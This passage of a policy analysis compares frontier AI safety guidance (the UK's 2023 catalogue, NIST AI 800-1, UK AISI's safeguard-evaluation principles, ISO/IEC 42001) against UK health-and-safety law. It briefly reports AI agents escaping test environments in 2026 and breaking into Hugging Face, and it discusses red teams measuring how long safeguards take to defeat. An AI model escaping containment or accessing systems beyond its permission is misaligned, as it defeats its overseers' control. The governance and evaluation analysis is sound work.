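Some of the practices go further than the EU Code. Before a large training run, a developer would describe the planned model to the government and explain why the run was safe enough, whereas the Code's Model Report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. The catalogue is vaguer in other places, such as when it recommends "sufficient time" for outside evaluators, where the Code suggests 20 business days.

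### Responsible capability scaling in detail

The longer entries each give a summary, then some background, then a set of practices. A practice typically opens with an instruction, such as "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'", followed by an explanation that mostly describes what developers "could" or "may" do. The entry on responsible capability scaling has seven categories of practice, and an auditor could check something in each.

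| Category of practice | What an auditor could check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before development and deployment, and keep monitoring | Whether the assessments exist, and their dates | How thorough they are, and how much weight the model's benefits get |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Whether the thresholds are older than the test results | Where the thresholds lie |
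| Commit to mitigations at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | Whether the promised mitigations are in place | Which mitigations to promise, and how much remaining risk to accept |
| Adapt mitigations to the stage of deployment | Whether small or reversible releases came before large or irreversible ones | What each stage requires |
| Prepare to pause | Whether a contingency plan exists, and whether customers know of it | How fast to act, and when to resume |
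| Share details with government and other developers | The dates and contents of the notices | What to withhold as commercially sensitive |
| Set up internal accountability and external verification | Whether the board signed off the policy, and who answers for key decisions | Who verifies, and how much they see |

Suppose a developer wants to avoid releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks, which is the catalogue's own example of an objective. "Significantly" is not testable, so the developer decides to count the increase as significant if the model breaks into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. It also sets a lower buffer threshold of one success in ten, so that it will act before a model reaches three. When a model passes the buffer, the developer informs the government and describes its planned mitigations. After adding them, it assesses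 the remaining risk and informs the government again before release.

An auditor could confirm each of these steps, but a rival could set its threshold at nine successes in ten, on an easier network, and pass the same audit.

The government wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. This is very close to the test of specificity, but the government left developers to write the thresholds. It also warned that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, so developers might also consider forecasts and unexpected findings. The warning is sensible, but considering such evidence brings back some of the discretion that testable thresholds were meant to remove.

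ALARP appears in the third category as an example of a criterion for accepting the remaining risk. The catalogue names the test but does not explain what it requires of a developer, so a British regulator would not learn this from it.

### A guide for readers of company policies

The government presented the document as a guide to help readers of company policies understand what a good one might look like, not as "government policy that must be enacted". It said organisations would be "best placed to determine" whether the measures applied to them. It also called the document a potential menu, endorsed no particular combination of measures, and warned that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

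In a statement to the UK Parliament after the summit, ministers described the catalogue as a way "to share best practice", although the press release had earlier said that no best practice existed yet. The press release was more accurate, because the catalogue contains many untried proposals.

HSE lists guidance from other government departments as a possible source of good practice, but such guidance counts only once HSE recognises it. Government publication alone is therefore not enough to make the catalogue good practice.

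It is also doubtful whether the catalogue counts as guidance. HSE's guidance describes what is normally enough to comply with the law, but the catalogue does not describe anything as enough. The UK Government's page for it labels it a "policy paper". The AI Standards Hub's online library of AI standards lists it, under the title *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, among reports, resolutions and position papers.

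### The catalogue against HSE's conditions

The catalogue covers risks and societal concerns fairly well. It deals with harm to individuals, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and with harm to many people at once through weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends that developers consider severe harms even when they are improbable, and consult outside groups about thresholds. It does not set a tolerable level for any of these risks.

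**Sacrifice and benefits.** The government considered the burden safeguards place on users, suggesting, for example, that developers sample blocked requests to estimate how often a filter blocks legitimate ones. But the catalogue doesn't estimate what any measure would cost a developer or how much harm it would prevent. Without those estimates, nobody can judge whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

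Technical feasibility varies by practice. Model cards were in use, and several developers had begun to implement responsible capability scaling. The untried measures fail this condition because the government itself warned about their feasibility.

The catalogue gives no figures for how well any safeguard works, but it describes some limits. For example, a model may work out dangerous information that developers removed from its training data.

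**Preference for eliminating hazards.** The catalogue includes measures that remove a hazard, such as taking weapons information out of the training data, and procedures such as identity checks. The government stated that the processes were in no order of importance, so a developer that relied entirely on procedures would follow the catalogue as closely as one that removed the hazard.

**Defined scope.** The government wrote the catalogue for "a very small number" of organisations and defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed today's most advanced. If "today" means October 2023, the definition now covers many ordinary models. If it moves with the technology, somebody has to decide which models qualify. The process on misuse also focuses on models that users access through the developer's own service, and acknowledges that many of its measures are unavailable once a developer releases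 the weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese developers increasingly release their models' weights, and that such models are hard to control afterwards.

**Clear specification.** The catalogue's practices are written down and easy to read, but developers can choose which to adopt, so a developer could adopt none of them without contradicting the document.

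The catalogue as a whole therefore does not qualify as recognised good practice, but a regulator could take individual practices from it and specify them precisely. One is reporting near misses to the government, which would need a definition of a near miss and a deadline. Another is rehearsing the withdrawal of a dangerous model.

### What became of it

The government had logged no revision of the catalogue by January 2026, and a label on the catalogue's page dates it to Rishi Sunak's Conservative administration. No single document has formally replaced it. Developers adopted its central idea, thresholds with matching mitigations, in their commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the AI Security Institute has since issued more technical guidance on testing.

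After AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, ministers turned to cyber security advice. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister argued that existing best practice, as advised by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents (Narayan, 2026). An HSE inspector similarly compares what was done with existing good practice after an accident. Narayan promised to consider clearer or stronger protections in the Cyber Assessment Framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and NCSC technical guidance. Neither this statement nor the one that followed in October mentions the 2023 catalogue.

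The statutory code would have legal standing, which the catalogue never had. But the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers services such as health, energy and transport, so the code would presumably apply to a hospital that uses AI agents before it applied to the company that trained them.

### Plans for binding rules

The Sunak government chose a voluntary approach to avoid stifling innovation. Labour promised in 2024 to bind the largest developers by law but has not yet done so. Its language became firmer in the autumn of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson in September as saying that nobody should assume existing rules would always be sufficient. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

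In 2023 the government thought developers were best placed to decide which safeguards applied to them. But Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage their own models' risks. Narayan also promised, in a Cabinet Office press release the same day, to "legislate wherever necessary", and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

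The planned measures were modest. Ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses, would plan a response to serious incidents involving AI agents, and would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the October amendment to the Bill.

The MPs' committee wanted much more, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Several of the ten gaps it identified match suggestions in the 2023 catalogue: outside verification, controls on internal use of a model, safety evidence before release, and incident reports. Three years after the catalogue, the committee found that developers were still not legally required to do these things. If the law imposed a duty to prevent harm, an approved code could also set out how to meet it.

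Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that Reynolds, the business secretary who rejected a frontier AI law in December, thinks dealing with AI risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin adds that, according to the Guardian, officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. This fear is reasonable because the Institute has that access only with the companies' consent. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already does this, and most of the leading American developers signed its Code, but Britain is a smaller market and would be easier to leave.

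### What use remains

The catalogue is broad, running from training data to the withdrawal of a released model, and its government author has no product to sell. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, said in the 2023 press release that the catalogue set "a new bar", though BCS was also one of the contributors. These strengths do not make up for the missing thresholds and duty. The catalogue is also dated, because its security process is mostly about keeping intruders out of a developer's systems, while the incidents of 2026 involved models escaping.

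However, the catalogue's age helps in one respect. Because *Edwards* requires a company to do the weighing before an accident, a court or inquiry may want to know what the company could have considered at the time. The catalogue shows that by October 2023 the government had publicly identified internet access as a stage of deployment that might need its own safeguards, and had warned that a model could cause harm through internal use alone. The six companies had seen the text even earlier, so they could not easily claim that these ideas were new to them.

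The catalogue is weaker evidence that a precaution was practicable, since the government did not vouch for that. The policies the companies published on the same day are better evidence. A developer that said in 2023 that it already used a safeguard would struggle to argue later that the safeguard was not feasible.

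## Guidance from NIST and the government AI institutes

The 2023 catalogue recommended that developers test their safeguards but left most of the method up to them. Government scientists have since developed much of that method, mainly at two institutions that have no power to compel developers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods, guidelines and standards. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Most of the centre's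 recent work still uses the abbreviation CAISI.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its guidance fits the third category on HSE's list of sources, guidance from other government departments. NIST is part of a foreign government, so HSE would more plausibly treat its documents like those of a standards-making organisation.

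### The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its context), measure, and manage. The framework remains current, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, still lists it.

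Mapping starts from the intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that an organisation states why it is developing the system, what the system requires, who has a stake in it, and which features of the setting matter. A bank can do this for a model that scores loan applications, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the model's uses, and the most dangerous uses are those the developer never intended. The paper adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models.

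Under the framework, each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance. Two assessors could therefore agree that a developer had carried out all four functions but disagree about whether its filter was strong enough.

The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, followed in July 2024. It applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. The profile is closer to frontier safeguards than the framework itself, but NIST wrote it for businesses that use chatbots as well as for the companies that develop them, and it does not specify how hard a safeguard must be to defeat.

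### AI 800-1 and the evidence it calls for

The US document closest to frontier safeguards is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). It deals with people who deliberately use a powerful general-purpose model to harm public safety, such as by developing a weapon or attacking a computer network. NIST sets seven objectives, suggests 20 practices for meeting them, and lists the documents that could show whether a developer carried out each practice.

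| Objective | Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risk | Anticipate capabilities | Existing models used for comparison, and the expected differences |
| | Create threat profiles | The profiles, how the developer chose them, and a plan for updates |
| | Assess risks | An assessment for each profile, with earlier predictions checked against events where possible |
| 2. Plan | Match mitigations to capabilities | The criteria used, and an argument that the mitigations are adequate |
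| | Make an organisational plan | Planned mitigations, and steps to take if tests find them inadequate |
| 3. Protect the model | Assess the risk of unauthorised access | Results of security tests and simulated break-ins |
| | Maintain security | A summary of the measures in place |
| 4. Measure risk | Evaluate capabilities | Tasks, results, sample data, and methods detailed enough to reproduce |
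| | Red-team safeguards | The team's goal, expertise, resources, access, time and results |
| 5. Mitigate before release | Implement safeguards | A list of safeguards, and evidence that they work |
| | Assess the remaining risk | The level of access and the assessed risk for each deployment |
| | Choose a deployment strategy | The basis for deciding that the risk was within tolerance |
| 6. Monitor and respond | Look for misuse | Monitoring methods for each distribution channel, and how the developer checks them |
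| | Respond to incidents | The response process, and who does what |
| | Set up reporting channels | Reporting policies, and an internal record of known weaknesses |
| | Protect outside researchers | Policies on disclosing flaws and on legal protection, and the process for giving vetted researchers access |
| | Offer bounties | The terms, and how to submit a flaw |
| 7. Disclose | Publish transparency reports | The public report |
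| | Share risk-management information | Who receives it, and what kinds |
| | Report misuse | The reporting process, with an example |

An auditor would find this much easier to work with than the British catalogue. NIST also suggests that a developer who prefers another practice should document it to a similar standard and explain why it works at least as well. HSE requires the same of a company that departs from good practice.

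A threat profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three types of non-state attacker: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organised violent group with some money and possibly access to a laboratory. If two developers test against the same attacker, an outsider can compare their results. The appendix also acknowledges that, to write a good profile, a company would need secret information that governments hold about real threats.

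The developer then estimates marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what people can already do. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices can complete a difficult laboratory step with a search engine, and 12 in 100 can with the model. The developer bases its assessment on the difference of 7 percentage points, which is the model's "uplift".

### Realistic attackers and missing pass marks

The red-teaming practice would be the most useful to a regulator. NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of the attacker in the threat profile, and making up for any shortfall. A developer that has only a week for testing might give the team extra access to the model or split a hard task into easier pieces. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and have no incentive to fail. An auditor could check all of this from the records.

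Red teams often cannot attempt the real harmful task, so they use a substitute. NIST recommends a substitute at least as easy as the real task, because failure at an easy task is evidence of failure at a harder one. For example, a model that cannot find security flaws in short pieces of code probably cannot find them in a large program. However, a model that succeeds at the easy task might still fail at the harder one. Developers can therefore use cheap tests to rule out a danger and keep expensive ones, such as laboratory trials with novices, for models that the cheap tests do not clear.

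NIST leaves developers to decide what result is good enough. It presents the practices as examples of how organisations can meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate", and each developer judges whether the remaining risk falls within its own tolerance. NIST recommends weighing the costs and benefits of mitigations, a task the 2023 catalogue gave no help with, and leaving a larger margin of safety where harm is more severe or less certain. It also recommends that developers not build a model that must stay secret to be safe until they have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk of theft. Few official documents give a condition for not building a model at all, but the developer judges whether it has met this one.

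The science may have been too immature at the time for NIST to set a pass mark. NIST describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle", with few techniques for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. SIIA, a software trade association, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist. The second draft acknowledges in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully. HSE would therefore have to decide whether each practice is technically feasible.

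NIST also excludes accidental harm from the document, which leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious user, so a developer could have followed all 20 practices and still had no plan for such an incident. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, noted that the guidelines do not cover bias or unlawful discrimination either, though it considered the narrow scope understandable (CDT, 2025).

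### An unfinished draft and its successors

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It does not appear to have published a final version. The second draft relies partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked later in January 2025.

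AI 800-1's draft status would not by itself prevent a British regulator from using it, since HSE can approve a code that another body only proposes to issue. But good practice needs revision as technology changes, and there may no longer be anyone to revise AI 800-1. Its account of model capabilities is already almost two years old.

CAISI has since concentrated on how to measure AI systems. It sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". NIST describes AI 800-3 as an argument for stating the statistical model behind an evaluation's results, and AI 800-4 as a review of practices and challenges in monitoring AI after release.

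These are useful subjects for a regulator. If a safeguard blocks 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, its observed failure rate is 1 per cent, but how well that rate predicts failures on other requests depends on how the evaluator chose the thousand. If they were all variations on ten basic questions, the test provides much less information than its size suggests. Others can check the claim more easily if the evaluator states the assumptions behind that choice. Even a perfect measurement does not determine whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable.

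NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much AI helps people to do something. The agency published the draft on 24 November 2026, with comments due by 22 February. Uplift is central to misuse risk, so the draft could eventually supply part of what AI 800-1 lacks.

CAISI also develops tests with industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The evaluation company Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with the centre and ran it on about 30 frontier models. Accuracy was generally around 50 per cent, and about 67 per cent for the best models. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Researchers had expected more refusals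 where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

A chemical safeguard is meant to make a model refuse in exactly those cases, so the test measures something a regulator would want to know. The questions are also unpublished, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them.

### The UK institute's five steps for evaluating safeguards

UK AISI has written the most direct government guidance on assessing whether safeguards work. The guidance covers misuse safeguards, which are technical measures to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, but not security against theft of the weights. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers.

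1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a policy into something its safeguards must achieve. "Users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some block harmful behaviour by a person who already has access, some keep dangerous people out altogether, and others keep the first two effective over time. A refusal, an identity check and a process for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks would be examples.
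3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red-teaming, tests on existing sets of questions, and automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. **Plan reassessment.** Attackers find new methods after release, so the developer sets a plan for regular retesting.
5. **Decide whether this is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification, shows it to relevant third parties for criticism, and may publish a redacted version.

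*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes a lightweight template that turns these steps into questions for the developer to answer. If several companies completed the template, a regulator could compare what each requires of its safeguards and how it tests them.

The first step adds the most specificity, because a test means little until someone has defined failure. AISI does not prescribe the requirement, so one developer could promise to stop novices and another to stop trained scientists, and both could complete the template properly.

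UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In the example, a hypothetical developer uses a red team to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses this estimate to model how many malicious users would persist, and so how much harm the safeguards prevent.

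The Code left open whether safeguards that take 40 hours to defeat are "sufficiently robust". A safety case gives assessors a way to argue about this. Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse the model, and one in ten would persist for 40 hours. About 20 would defeat the safeguards. If somebody then posts a one-hour method online, and nine in ten would persist for that long, the figure rises to 180. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter and why one test before release is not enough. It does not establish whether 20 successful misusers a year would be tolerable.

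The industry has not settled on common measures either. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. It recommends shared benchmarks and standard reporting, including on how often a safeguard refuses harmless requests. A regulator could recognise AISI's five steps as a procedure today, but would have to set the required level of protection itself.

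### The international network

The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring and evaluating AI.

If several governments supported a list of agreed practices and open questions, a British regulator could recognise those practices more safely than one country's preferences, particularly when most developers are abroad. The open questions would show where a fixed rule is premature. But the network has no power over developers, and governments that agree on how to test a model may still disagree on how safe it must be.

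### Force through negligence law

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but American courts might give it legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Someone who is harmed can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care, and the court can look at published standards to decide what reasonable care required. A developer that ignored NIST's AI Risk Management Framework might have to explain why it did less than a government agency recommended.

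Kierans and colleagues rely partly on a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By this reasoning, a developer could not defend a weak filter on the grounds that its competitors' filters were just as weak.

American law compares cost and risk much as *Edwards* does, but demands less. In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, expressed the comparison as a formula: a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the accident times the loss. Suppose a filter would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a £1 billion loss, so that *P* × *L* is £1 million. Under the formula, the developer would have to install the filter if it cost £900,000, but not if it cost £2 million. Under ALARP,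 the developer would probably have to install it even at £2 million, since a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate when the possible loss is so large.

The tugboat case also limits the argument, because if common practice does not settle what is reasonable, neither does a voluntary standard. A developer could therefore win or lose whether or not it followed NIST's guidance. The person suing must normally prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, whereas an ACOP can shift part of that burden to the defendant.

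Causation would be especially difficult to prove if a criminal had used the model. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to have a responsibility similar to that of nuclear operators, who are liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. They also recognise that a catastrophe could cost more than any industry could pay. Courts can award damages only after the harm, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of larger ones deters it little more.

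A vague standard is also weak evidence. A lawyer could use AI 800-1 to ask why a developer had no threat profiles or had never tested its safeguards, but not to prove that a particular filter was too weak. The developer would reply that the text was only a draft and allowed alternatives. Kierans and colleagues want the AI Risk Management Framework to require companies to document how they trade off risks against other aims, and to guard against the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, a practice researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

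### Statutes and contracts

Some American statutes mention NIST. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to certain companies that discover their own violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. But the law prohibits only a short list of practices, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, and would not help a court decide whether a model's biological safeguards were adequate. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, also named the AI Risk Management Framework, but it covered decisions in areas such as employment and lending. California's law on frontier developers refers more generally to national standards.

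Government purchasing is another possible route. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluating AI systems during procurement. This agreement does not bind developers, but a large customer can refuse to buy from a company whose systems fail its tests. The British government could do the same through its own contracts without waiting for a frontier AI law.

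### Public funding, political control and access

Governments fund and staff the institutes, so their guidance differs from a code that an industry writes for itself, but companies can still influence the text. The AI Alliance, launched by IBM and Meta, said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of AI 800-1. AISI also consulted frontier developers on its principles. HSE consults industry too, so consultation is no reason to reject either document, and NIST's comment process was open to critics of the companies as well.

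Dependence on particular firms is more troubling. Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025, so a frontier developer now part-owns the company that built CAISI's chemistry test. The government chose the subject, and nothing suggests that Meta influenced the questions. Still, a regulator would want a rule about such ties before relying on the results.

CAISI is also small and exposed to politics. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

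In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to please the industry, though others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. The article also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had asked in August why its reports on particular AI systems had ceased. NIST released the uplift draft about two weeks after the article, so work on guidance, at least, has continued.

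The centre's purpose has changed as well. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas as spreading the use of AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Safeguards fit under secure deployment, but a body that promotes a technology has a reason to judge its faults leniently. A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would protect the centre from abolition by executive order, but not from presidential pressure to change its findings.

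AISI has more money and a steadier remit, and it tests the latest models, including in simulated attacks on company networks. But it gets those models through partnerships with the companies that make them, as techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, explains. It can still publish demanding principles, but it has to be careful about announcing that a particular company has failed to meet them.

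techUK (2024) reported that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and that it would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. Outsiders therefore cannot check the tests, and a developer could not cite an AISI evaluation as proof that it had met an ALARP duty.

Both institutes run their own evaluations, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* exaggerates in saying that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by evaluators they select. But the companies control whether the institutes' evaluations can happen. If Parliament gave a regulator the right to examine models, AISI's staff could apply their existing methods without the developer's permission.

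## ISO/IEC 42001 and the difference between management and technical standards

A developer can follow the guidance from NIST or the AI Security Institute, but neither body certifies compliance. Companies can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have one. Standards from these bodies come fourth on HSE's list of possible sources of good practice, so a regulator looking for a standard to recognise might well start with ISO/IEC 42001.

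ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews its work, but it does not specify a level of safety. A technical standard, by contrast, states what a product or control must achieve and how to test it.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Like ISO's other management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. A company plans how to manage its AI risks, carries out the plan, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), contain the requirements that a certifier audits.

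| Clause | Stage | What a frontier developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Which activities the system covers, and whom they affect |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | An AI policy from top management, and assigned responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Methods for assessing and treating risk, an impact assessment process, and objectives |
| 7. Support | Plan | Resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
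| 8. Operation | Do | Records showing that it carried out the assessments and treatments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitoring results, internal audits and management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Act | The causes of any failures, and what it did about them |

Clause 6 matters most for safeguards. Schellman, an American firm that audits companies against the standard, explains that a company must assess how likely each AI risk is and what it could do to the company, individuals and society. The company then compares the result with its risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard does not supply these criteria. According to the compliance company Speeki, they depend on the organisation's appetite for risk, and any method of assessment will do if it is consistent and documented.

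Annex A of the standard lists possible controls. Mohandas counts 38 of them, under nine objectives, in a blog post for a network of women in cybersecurity. According to the training company RiskProfs, they cover areas such as data, the system's life cycle, information for users, and suppliers. The control on verification and validation, for example, requires the organisation to define how it will test a system and to specify criteria for using the tests, but it does not set a pass mark.

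A company does not have to adopt every control, but it must produce a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. ISO/IEC add that the statement must reflect all the risks the company has identified and the measures it took against them. A regulator who could demand only one document from a certified developer should probably ask for this statement.

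### Who certifies, and what the certificates cover

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies, and national accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) in January 2026 as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), contains the requirements for certifiers.

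An outside audit is more independent than a developer's own declaration, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. BSI, which sells audits against international standards, also helps write those standards as Britain's national standards body. When IBM announced a certificate for its Granite models, it praised the "steadfast independence" of its auditor, Schellman, and described their relationship as trusted and long-term. The process took under three months, and Schellman found no nonconformities. IBM may have prepared well, but a clean result is also less surprising when a company sets its own criteria.

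The certificates differ in scope:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The announcement does not say which products or activities the certificate covers.
- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system covering its consumer and business products and models, in its roles as both producer and provider of AI.
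- **Google.** Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- **Microsoft.** Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* names those two products, the first of which includes OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

Google's scope covers products that customers use, which may not include training and testing a new Gemini model. OpenAI's wording is broader because it includes models and the role of producer. But a phrase on a web page does not show whether auditors looked at internal evaluations, where OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026. Under clause 4, the company determines the boundaries of its management system, so a certificate means little to anyone who does not know those boundaries.

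Certifiers limit what they promise. A certificate that EY CertifyPoint issued to Google for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, states that audits rely on samples and that the certificate is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" against the standard.

### How two very different developers could both pass

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The first decides that any measurable help to a novice is unacceptable. It filters what users type and what the model writes, checks the identity of anyone who wants advanced biology features, and will not release the model until a skilled red team needs at least 100 hours to defeat these safeguards. The second accepts the risk unless the model would help a trained scientist more than published papers do. It relies on training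 the model to refuse, and a determined amateur can get past the refusals in an afternoon.

Both developers have an AI policy, an executive who answers for it, written criteria, a risk assessment and a matching statement of applicability. They audit themselves every year and fix the problems they find. A certifier could pass both, because each has reduced the risk to the level it set for itself. An auditor who thought the second developer reckless would struggle to find a clause it had broken.

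The audit could still catch some failures. If the first developer's red team got through the safeguards in ten hours and the company released the model anyway, without recording a decision, the company would have broken its own process. A developer that had never considered misuse would also fall short, because the standard requires it to assess consequences for society. The certificate is therefore some evidence that the company considered the danger and made somebody responsible for it.

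ISO/IEC 42001 certification is not evidence that the safeguards work. Speeki warns that certification does not mean anyone has approved or validated each AI system, and CEPA likewise says that it does not show whether Claude can be misused. Anthropic claimed more for its certificate, presenting it as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing". An auditor can confirm that the testing took place and followed the company's procedure, but the standard does not define how to measure rigour.

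### IEC 61508, a technical standard with failure rates

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform a safety function, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 3 means the average probability of failure when needed is at least 1 in 10,000 but below 1 in 1,000.

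Suppose the reactor's pressure would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the company can tolerate an explosion at most once every 20,000 years. The trip may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 3. Engineers estimate the actual figure from how often the sensors and valves fail and how often staff test them. Two assessors with the same data should get nearly the same answer. A trip that fails once in every 500 times would not qualify, even if the company's paperwork were excellent.

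This is much closer to what a regulator needs, and HSE has long used IEC 61508 as a benchmark for such systems. But under the standard, the company or its regulator still decides how often an explosion is tolerable. In their 2026 paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI has no such limits, so a developer would have to choose its own target even with a perfect equivalent of IEC 61508.

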